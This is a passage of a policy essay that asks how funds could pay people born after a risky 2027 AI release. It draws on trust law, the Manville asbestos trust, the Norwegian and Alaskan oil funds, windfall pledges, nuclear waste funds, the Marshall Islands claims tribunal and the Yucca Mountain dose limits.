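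In a trust case, the judge can simply compare what an unborn beneficiary would receive under the old terms and the new ones. But a judge with similar power over the 2027 release would have had to decide whether it was for Ben's benefit, which would have raised the non-identity problem again.

### Time limits, and why charities escape them

English law restricts how far into the future a private trust can reach. According to the Ministry of Justice's notes on the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, courts developed the rule against perpetuities at the end of the seventeenth century to limit one generation's control over property that later generations would use. Traditionally, a beneficiary's interest had to take effect within 21 years of the death of someone alive at the time of the gift. A gift in a will to the first of A's children to reach 21 was valid, but a gift to the first to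 become a doctor was void if none was a doctor yet, because a child might qualify more than 21 years after A's death.

The period is now 125 years "and no other period". A trust that began in 2028 could therefore pay Chidi when he turns 18 in 2138, but not a child born in 2160. Some American states, such as South Dakota, have abolished the rule.

In England, the number of beneficiaries would be another problem for a private trust for everyone on Earth. In the 1980s, West Yorkshire's county council tried to put £400,000 in trust for the county's roughly 2.5 million inhabitants, and the High Court held that the group was too large for the trust to be workable.

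Charitable trusts, however, can last for ever, as *Charities and the rule against perpetuities* (2008) discusses. Church Law & Tax's *Charitable Trusts and the Rule Against Perpetuities* quotes an American appeals court, which explained that this is allowed because such trusts serve purposes of permanent benefit to the public. A charity could therefore fund AI safety research or help poor people for as long as its money lasted.

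However, a charity serves a purpose, so Ben could not demand a share of its money as the beneficiary of a private trust can. A public official, such as an attorney general, usually enforces the charity's duties. A fund that paid everyone the same cash sum, rich or poor, might not count as charitable.

English charities also face a limit on saving. Around 1800, Peter Thellusson's will caused a public outcry because it directed trustees to accumulate the income from his large estate until all his living descendants had died. Parliament responded by restricting how long trustees could accumulate income. The 2009 Act removed that restriction for private trusts but generally limits charities to 21 years, unless a court or the Charity Commission provides otherwise. A charity for the people of 2120 could not simply save all its dividends until then, although it could keep shares that rose in price.

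A legislature can avoid all these limits by creating a fund by statute. The difficulty is that a later legislature can change the statute.

### The Manville asbestos trust

The trustees of the Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust hold money for claimants whom nobody can yet count. Johns-Manville was once the world's largest producer of asbestos, a mineral whose fibres can cause cancer decades after people breathe them in. Motley Rice's *Johns Manville & Asbestos* says the company was solvent when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982 but could not know how much it owed because new lawsuits kept arriving.

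Many people who had breathed Johns-Manville's asbestos were still healthy and did not know they would ever have a claim. In 1984 the bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Leon Silverman, to represent them in the negotiations. A trust opened in 1988 and took over the company's liability to present and future victims. Congress later wrote this arrangement into bankruptcy law, so a court that approves such an asbestos trust must appoint a representative for future claimants.

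In *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*, Lederer (2005), the trust's finance chief, told a Senate committee that the company's 1986 plan had predicted between 83,000 and 100,000 claims over the trust's whole life, and enough money to pay them all in full. More than 100,000 arrived within twelve months. The trust had been paying early claims in full, first come, first served, but in 1990 a court found that it could not pay everyone. The trust stopped nearly all payments until 1995, then resumed at a tenth of each claim's value. It halved that share in 2001 after another wave of claims.

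| When the trust paid | Share of a claim's value | Payment on a claim worth $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First years | 100% | $100,000 |
| 1995 to 2000 | 10% | $10,000 |
| From 2001 | 5% | $5,000 |
| 2013 | 7.5% | $7,500 |
| 2025 | 5.1% | $5,100 |

The 2013 figure comes from the Pennsylvania General Assembly's list of asbestos trusts (2013). Someone who claimed at the start could receive about twenty times as much as someone with the same illness who claims now. According to Motley Rice, a law firm whose members advise the trust, the trust had paid over $5 billion to more than a million people by 2026, an average of roughly $5,000 each. In 2024 it settled 13,572 claims for about $49.5 million.

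Silverman's appointment gave future claimants a representative, but there was still no reliable forecast of how many claims they would file. In 1983 the epidemiologist Alexander Walker had made a central estimate of 45,000 claims by 2009. He also warned that the total could pass 600,000 if large numbers of people with only slight changes on their X-rays filed. By September 2005 the trust had received about 692,000 claims. Lederer concluded that seemingly extreme outcomes deserve more attention than forecasters usually give them.

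The Manville asbestos trust had two advantages that a fund for everyone born after the 2027 release would lack. Most of its future claimants were already alive when it opened and had already breathed the dust, so they could say that a more careful company would have left them healthier. Scientists also knew roughly how asbestos exposure leads to cancer. Trustees of the new fund could still avoid Manville's early mistake by promising each person a share of what the fund can afford instead of a fixed sum.

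### What $100 billion could pay

An endowment follows this approach by spending a set percentage of its value each year. Take an AI fund of $100 billion that earns 4% a year after inflation and spends 3%. It grows by 1% a year, so after a century it holds

$100 billion × 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ $270 billion.

If it spends 5%, it shrinks by 1% a year and ends with $100 billion × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about $37 billion. Dividing each year's spending among that year's births, at the 2025 rate of 132 million, gives very small payments:

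| Yearly spending | Payment per newborn in the first year | Payment per newborn after 100 years | Fund after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $23 | $61 | $270 billion |
| 4% | $30 | $30 | $100 billion |
| 5% | $38 | $14 | $37 billion |

The 3% rule pays less than the 5% rule at first but more after about 26 years. Over the century it pays out about $511 billion, compared with $317 billion under the 5% rule. The larger total does not make it fairer, because it gives a child born in 2128 nearly three times as much as one born in 2028, though the later child will probably be richer. Spending 4% gives both children the same amount if the number of births stays the same.

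These results depend heavily on the return. If the fund earned only 2% a year and spent 3%, it would have $37 billion left after a century. A larger fund that gave every newborn $5,000 would pay out $660 billion a year, which requires $22 trillion in capital at a 3% spending rate. At the American value for preventing a death, even $5,000 would cover only one year of the danger Ben faces.

Finding each child and opening an account could also use up much of the $23. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that about 150 million children under five had not had their births registered. With amounts this small, vaccines or schools would probably do more for the children than cash.

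### Norway and Alaska

Norway and Alaska have both built large funds from oil money, and for decades they have had to choose between saving and spending it. Norway's government puts its oil and gas income into a fund that was worth just over $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $370,000 for each Norwegian. Alaska's Permanent Fund holds a little over $80 billion and pays cash to residents every year.

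| | Norway | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| Money coming in | The state's income from oil and gas | At least 25% of the state's mineral royalties |
| Spending rule | About 3% of the fund a year on average, the expected return after inflation | Up to 5% a year of the fund's average value over five earlier years |
| What protects the capital | A guideline that parliament has followed since 2001 | The state constitution, which protects the principal but not the accumulated earnings |
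| How a child born in 2031 benefits | Through public services | Through a yearly dividend and public services |

Norway's rule is more cautious. It began at 4%, and the government lowered it to 3% in 2017 because it expected lower returns. Parliament may spend more in a bad year, as it did during the pandemic in 2020. Alaska's 5% preserves the fund's value only if investments earn about 5% after inflation. With the 4% return assumed above, the fund would slowly shrink.

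Alaska's constitution offers stronger legal protection than Norway's guideline, but only for the principal. A simple majority of legislators can spend the accumulated earnings, and the legislature sets the dividend each year. When the governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half, the state's highest court upheld the cut. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, although prices had more than tripled.

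Alaska originally planned to pay residents according to how long they had lived there since statehood in 1959. A resident since statehood would have received $1,050 in the first year, and a recent arrival $50. The United States Supreme Court struck down the plan in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) because it treated newer citizens unequally. A similar plan that pays people for the years they have lived with an AI system has a better justification, because those years measure their exposure to a danger.

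### Windfall pledges and AI funds

The best-known proposal for sharing AI profits is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). AI firms would sign a binding promise, before they are rich, to donate part of any extremely high profits, such as yearly profits above 1% of world output. With world output at about $120 trillion, that threshold is $1.2 trillion. A firm that had promised 20% of profits above that would have to make $1.7 trillion in profit in a year before it owed $100 billion.

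O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law permits a firm to make this promise, because it will probably never take effect and so costs shareholders little. But the promise is a poor way to compensate people for risk, because a firm could endanger everyone and still owe nothing if it earned an ordinary profit or went bankrupt. The extra $40 billion from the 2027 release would fall far short of the threshold for payment. The proposal is mainly about inequality and lost jobs. Ben would also have no contract to enforce, because the firm would make its promise to a separate body that distributes the money.

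OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. From 2019 it capped what investors could earn and assigned anything above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled it. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured and replaced the caps with shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and the right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. The foundation said it would first commit $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI risks. As a charity it can last indefinitely, but people born later cannot demand any of its money.

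The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, by contrast, hold power for the public's benefit and have no money to pass on to Ben. They can choose a majority of the company's board, but their special shares give them no part of the profits.

Both companies have also suggested public funds. In October 2025 Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among the measures governments might consider if AI changes the economy quickly. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The amount left for Chidi would depend on the same choice between spending 3% and 5%.

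In July 2025, the US Congress passed a law that provides money for people who did not yet exist. The government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and the child generally cannot withdraw it before the year she turns 18. A child conceived in 2027 is entitled to the money without showing that anybody wronged her, but one conceived in 2031 would get nothing unless Congress extended the programme.

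For AI accidents that leave survivors, some writers prefer liability shared across the industry. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would make other AI companies pay when one causes a catastrophe and cannot cover the damages, with riskier companies paying more. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, examines pooled compensation funds as a model for harms that cross borders, but does not propose a particular design. Shared liability could have helped Manville's later claimants, because the money would not have had to come from Manville alone. But it compensates people for injuries after they happen, so Ben would receive nothing for a danger he lives through unharmed.

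### How the money could be lost

A fund for later-born people can pay them only if extinction has not happened. But if the developer hands $100 billion to trustees before the release, it gives up the money whether or not extinction follows. Requiring the money in advance closes the loophole in Nate Soares's proposal, under which a developer could merely promise a share of its future wealth.

Politicians may take the money long before any catastrophe. Ireland set up a National Pensions Reserve Fund in 2001 to help pay for pensions from 2025, and the law barred withdrawals before then. After the financial crisis, parliament changed the law and ministers directed about €20 billion from the fund into two failing banks. Rescuing the banks may have been reasonable, but future pensioners had no separate representative who could refuse. A constitutional rule or a foreign trustee would make such withdrawals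 harder, though either might also stop trustees from spending the money on safety when that would help later people more.

The fund might also lose value because of what it owns. Austern (2002) told the Senate that the Manville trust began with about $2 billion in assets, including shares in Johns-Manville. Victims therefore depended partly on the success of the company that had injured them. After Berkshire Hathaway bought the company in 2001, the trust could spread its investments more widely.

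An AI fund that holds shares in AI companies would have the same weakness. If such shares make up 60% of a $100 billion fund and fall by 70% after a serious accident, the fund loses $42 billion just as injured people begin to claim compensation. Its trustees might also hesitate to support a safety rule that would reduce the value of its shares. But a fund with no AI shares would miss much of the growth that people born later are supposed to share. Norway's fund holds small stakes in thousands of companies, which limits the damage from any one of them, but Nvidia and Microsoft are among its largest investments.

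## What nuclear waste funds have done for later generations

Nuclear power is the closest existing example of an industry paying in advance for a danger that will long outlast it. As in Parfit's Risky Policy, living people use the electricity and leave the waste to later generations. But since the early 1980s, several governments have charged nuclear electricity producers for dealing with that waste, and have held much of the money for decades.

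### The American fund

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the federal government responsible for disposing of spent fuel, the highly radioactive fuel removed from a reactor after use. The text in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020) calls for precautions so that the waste does not harm health or the environment "for this or future generations". Power companies signed contracts with the Department of Energy under which they would pay fees and the department would start taking their fuel by 31 January 1998.

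The statute (reproduced on govinfo) set the fee at a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of it in a year contributed $10. Companies also owed a one-time payment for electricity they had generated before April 1983. They still owe about $2.8 billion for that electricity, including interest, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025*.

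The department missed the 1998 deadline and still has nowhere to put the fuel. In 1987 Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and in 2002 approved the site over the state's objection. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010. Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), which reprints a congressional committee's memo, attributes the decision to policy rather than any technical fault. According to the memo, more than 99,000 tons of spent fuel from civilian reactors are held at 75 sites in 33 states. Yucca Mountain is still the only candidate site the law authorizes, but it has no funding, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in August. The department is now negotiating with six states that might host new nuclear sites, possibly including disposal.

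State regulators and the nuclear industry went to court to stop the fee. In November 2013 a federal appeals court held that the Department of Energy could not charge for disposal while it had no viable alternative to Yucca Mountain, according to ELR's *National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy* (2013). The department had to show that the fee matched the cost of disposal, but its estimates ran from a shortfall of $2 trillion to a surplus of $4.9 trillion, a range the judges called useless. Cawley (2015) told Congress that without an identifiable plan for the waste, the department had no legal basis for charging the fee.

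Collection stopped in May 2014. The fee had been raising about $750 million a year, and the fund then held $31 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tiny nuclear waste fee added up to billions* (2014). The balance has kept growing because of interest. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* gives the totals from 1983 to September 2025:

| | Billions of dollars |
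|---|---|
| Payments from power companies | 21.8 |
| Interest and other income | 37.3 |
| Payments for military waste | 3.8 |
| Spending on Yucca Mountain and related work | 7.5 |
| Other spending | 4.0 |
| Balance | 51.4 |

In the last of those years the fund earned $1.9 billion, while the whole programme spent $22 million.

The government invests the fund's fees in its own Treasury securities, which means it has borrowed the cash and spent it on other things. To build a repository, it would have to raise the money again through taxes or new borrowing, and Congress would have to approve the spending. Congress authorized $12 million from the fund for 2025.

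Meanwhile, the power companies have had to store the fuel themselves and have sued the government for the cost. By September 2025 the government had paid them $12.2 billion and expected to pay another $38.6 billion to $44.3 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2025 DOE Agency Financial Report* (2025). The total could exceed $50 billion, about as much as the fund holds. But the money comes from general taxation, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2002 that the department could not use the waste fund for these damages.

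An American born in 2000 pays taxes towards storing waste from electricity that other people used in the 1970s. The waste fund fee was supposed to prevent this. The compensation goes to power companies for a broken contract, not to anyone for living with the waste.

The government has changed the contract for new reactors. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) found that the government may not have to collect their waste for several generations, and may owe little or nothing if it still hasn't collected it by then. That would protect taxpayers from lawsuits but leave more of the cost with whoever owns the waste at that time.

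### Finland and Sweden

In Finland, the government calculates each year what it would cost to deal with all existing waste, including the reactors, if the power stations closed. The companies must pay whatever the fund lacks, so if the bill is €3 billion and the fund holds €2.9 billion, they pay €100 million. If good investments have pushed the fund above its target, they get money back. For decades the companies could borrow up to three quarters of their share if they provided security for the loan.

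Sweden charges nuclear companies a fee for each kilowatt-hour, as the United States did, but the Swedish government sets a separate fee for each company and normally reviews it every three years. The fees have been a few öre, or a few tenths of an American cent. Companies stop paying fees on a reactor when it closes, so they must also provide guarantees to cover the shortfall if it closes early.

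| | United States | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 0.1 cent per kilowatt-hour until 2014, now nothing | Whatever the fund lacks each year | A fee per kilowatt-hour that the government revises |
| Who holds the money | The Treasury, in government debt | A state fund outside the budget | A separate government agency |
| Approximate size | $51 billion | €3 billion | 80 billion kronor |
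| Who must build the repository | The federal government | A company that two power producers own | A company that the reactor owners own |
| Repository in late 2026 | None | Licensed but not yet operating | Under construction |

Finland's government licensed the world's first repository for spent nuclear fuel on 22 October 2026 (Posiva, *Historiallinen päätös*, 2026), 22 years after construction began (eNCA, *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository*, 2026). Posiva, which built the repository, will seal the fuel in about 3,300 copper canisters, pack them in clay and leave them 430 metres down in bedrock for at least 100,000 years (Joule Post, *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026*, 2026). Joule Post expects disposal to start in the first half of 2027, but Posiva has given no date, and the safety regulator must first carry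 out a final inspection. Sweden broke ground on a similar repository at Forsmark in January 2025.

Finland and Sweden have much less waste than the United States, and in both countries the local council agreed to host the repository. The American fund is many times larger, so money was not the main difference. It probably also helped that Finnish and Swedish power companies remain responsible for their own waste, so a delay costs them money. In the United States, the government took over disposal along with the fees, and taxpayers pay for the delay.

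In Finland, Posiva expects to fill its repository by the 2120s and then close it, after which the state becomes responsible for the fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). If a canister leaked in 2300, people living nearby would have to seek compensation from the state, because the waste fund sets aside no money for them.

### Paying for canisters instead of people

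All three funds pay to contain the danger. The money can be spent on tunnels, canisters and inspections, and in Finland and Sweden also on dismantling reactors. None of it compensates people for their exposure to the risk, even if they live beside stored waste for eighty years.

American law comes closest to an exception. It offers $20 million a year, once fuel starts arriving, to a state that agrees to host a repository and gives up its right to object. Nevada never accepted, and the money would in any case have gone to the state government in exchange for its consent.

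Engineers can contain nuclear waste without solving the non-identity problem, because a canister protects whoever lives above it, whether or not they would have been born if the reactors had never opened. Several of the views on later-born people, including Parfit's and Kumar's, could justify the expense of containment.

*The Ethical Aspects of Choosing a Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Pronskikh 2024) uses the non-identity problem to argue against one way of protecting later people. Behnam Taebi had proposed mining less uranium and recycling spent fuel, which would leave later people more uranium and less dangerous waste. Pronskikh objects that conserving resources on that scale would change how people live so much that different people would be born. But decades of digging at Olkiluoto, where Posiva is building its repository, also affect who meets whom, and so who is born. If the argument defeated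 Taebi's proposal, it would also defeat the case for burying waste there in canisters. Pronskikh makes a better, practical objection that the reactors needed for recycling are riskier for the people who live near them now.

Pronskikh also observes that if one generation leaves the next a damaged environment, it is unclear what compensation the earlier generation could offer or how later people could collect it. The waste funds avoid this question because they are meant to prevent the damage.

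### The Marshall Islands tribunal

A fund in the Marshall Islands paid people for nuclear harm and ran out of money. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958, while it governed the islands. An agreement between the two governments took effect in 1986. It created a $150 million fund and provided for a Nuclear Claims Tribunal to decide who should receive compensation.

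The governments expected the fund to earn enough to pay out $270 million over fifteen years. They assigned $183.75 million to the people of the four worst affected atolls and only $45.75 million to the tribunal's awards. Most of the rest was for health care and the tribunal's running costs.

For personal injuries, the tribunal published a list of illnesses with a fixed sum for each, up to $125,000. Claimants who had been in the islands during the tests did not have to prove that radiation had caused their illness. The list included severe intellectual disability in children born between May and September 1954 whose mothers were on Rongelap or Utrik that March, when fallout from the largest test reached both atolls. These children had already been conceived by then, so the non-identity problem does not affect their claims. The tribunal awarded more than $90 million for injuries, of which about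 $23 million remained unpaid. Many claimants died before receiving the full amount.

The awards for damage to land were far larger:

| Atoll | Year of award | Award | Paid by the tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enewetak | 2000 | $341 million | $1.6 million |
| Bikini | 2001 | $563 million | $2.3 million |
| Utrik | 2006 | $307 million | Nothing |
| Rongelap | 2007 | $1,031 million | Nothing |

The awards total more than $2.2 billion, and the tribunal paid less than 0.2% of that. These communities also received other money from the agreement and from Congress, and the tribunal took earlier payments into account when it set the awards.

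Bikini's award included $278 million for lost use of the land, $251.5 million for restoring it and about $34 million for hardship. Like the island community Edward Page describes, the people of the atoll could claim as a group, without showing that each islander was worse off. Cleaning the soil can benefit islanders born after the tests.

The 1986 agreement was also a "full settlement of all claims, past, present and future". When the fund proved too small, the Marshall Islands asked Congress for more, but in 2005 the Bush administration advised that the United States had no legal duty to pay. American courts dismissed the islanders' lawsuits, and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeals. Under a new agreement that Congress approved in 2024, the United States is providing about $700 million for a trust fund that can help the affected communities, but it does not accept that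 it owes the unpaid awards.

The negotiators fixed the size of the fund before any tribunal had measured the losses. A government that settled all future claims with an AI developer in 2027 would know even less about what those claims might be worth.

### The million-year limits at Yucca Mountain

American regulators have also had to decide how much danger people may leave to distant generations. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled that a repository at Yucca Mountain must not expose a nearby resident to more than 15 millirem of radiation a year. (Americans receive about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.) The rule set this limit for the first 10,000 years and no limit after that.

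Congress had told the EPA to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, whose experts found no scientific reason to end the safety standard at 10,000 years. The largest radiation doses might come much later, after the canisters had corroded, and the experts thought scientists could assess the site's safety for about a million years. In *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA* (2004), a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off because it departed from that advice.

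The EPA then set two limits. In 2005 it proposed to keep 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and allow 350 after that. In the final rule of 2008 it lowered the later limit to 100:

| Period | Highest yearly dose | Approximate yearly chance of a fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 years | 15 millirem | 1 in 116,000 |
| From 10,000 to 1 million years | 100 millirem | 1 in 17,000 |

These limits allow someone living 20,000 years from now to be exposed to nearly seven times as much risk as someone living 2,000 years from now. The EPA justified the difference by saying that predictions become less certain over such long periods and that 100 millirem is a widely accepted limit for the public. Uncertainty is a weak reason to allow a higher dose, since a millirem does the same harm whether or not anyone could predict it. But if the limit had been too strict for any builder to show that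 a site met it, the waste would have stayed above ground, where it may be more dangerous. The Department of Energy's own model predicted doses of no more than about 2 millirem, well below both limits.

Even the weaker limit gives people in the distant future far more protection than ordinary discounting would. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today counts as much as about 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now, and deaths 10,000 years from now count for practically nothing.

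The rule protects an imaginary person who lives about 18 kilometres from the repository, eats like the area's present residents and drinks two litres of local well water a day. As in Kumar's argument, somebody may one day fit this description, and the dose limit works as a security minimum. Ben's yearly risk of 1 in 2,000 is about 58 times the risk allowed by the EPA's limit for the first 10,000 years, and nearly nine times that allowed for the rest of the million years. The EPA set a safety limit for the future resident but did not say what anyone would owe her if the repository exceeded it.

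### How far the comparison with AI holds

Four features of nuclear waste make these funds possible, and AI shares them only in part.

| Feature | Nuclear waste | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| A known waste product | Spent fuel that people can count and guard | No equivalent |
| A measurable basis for a fee | Kilowatt-hours | Revenue or computing power, but neither measures danger |
| A fix that money can buy | A deep repository | Better safety, without a known way to remove the danger |
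| Survivors if it fails | Yes | Yes after an accident, but not after extinction |

Physicists know what spent fuel contains and how quickly its radioactivity falls. Files containing an AI system's weights can be guarded or deleted, but their size and number don't indicate how dangerous they are. The danger depends on what the system can do and how people use it, and both can change after its release.

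Measuring something to charge for is easier. A government could raise the $20 billion a year that safeguards against the 2027 system were supposed to cost by taking 10% of $200 billion in AI revenue. But two AI systems with the same revenue can differ enormously in danger, whereas each kilowatt-hour from a given reactor leaves roughly the same amount of waste. A developer that gave away the weights of a dangerous system would owe nothing under a tax on revenue. A government could vary the rate according to safety tests, as Sweden varies its fee by company, but the rates would match the danger only as well as the tests measured it.

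A more serious difference is that AI risk has no definite fix. Finland can calculate a bill because engineers know what they intend to build, but nobody can say what it would cost to make an advanced AI system safe for a century. If Congress copied the 1982 Act and allowed only a fee that matched the cost of a solution, officials might again present estimates too wide for a court to accept. Congress could avoid this by charging for research and inspections without promising that they would remove the danger. The American fund also shows that money can accumulate for decades without making anyone safer.

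A waste fund depends less on there being survivors than a compensation fund does. The repository it pays for would be worth building even if a leak could kill everyone, because its purpose is to prevent the leak. The Marshall Islands tribunal needed living people to bring claims, so a similar body could handle claims over AI accidents but not over extinction.

Nuclear waste stays dangerous after the reactors shut down, but the operator of the 2027 AI system can still end the danger by switching it off, unless someone has made copies that can't be recalled. By then, however, hospitals and food suppliers may depend on the system. Finland's rule would suit that problem well. Each year a regulator could estimate the cost of shutting the system down safely and replacing what people rely on, and the operator would have to pay any shortfall in the fund. If the estimate rose from $30 billion in 2040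 to $36 billion in 2041, and the fund held $31 billion, the operator would pay $5 billion. Ben would receive no cash, but a shortage of money would no longer be a reason to keep exposing him to the danger.
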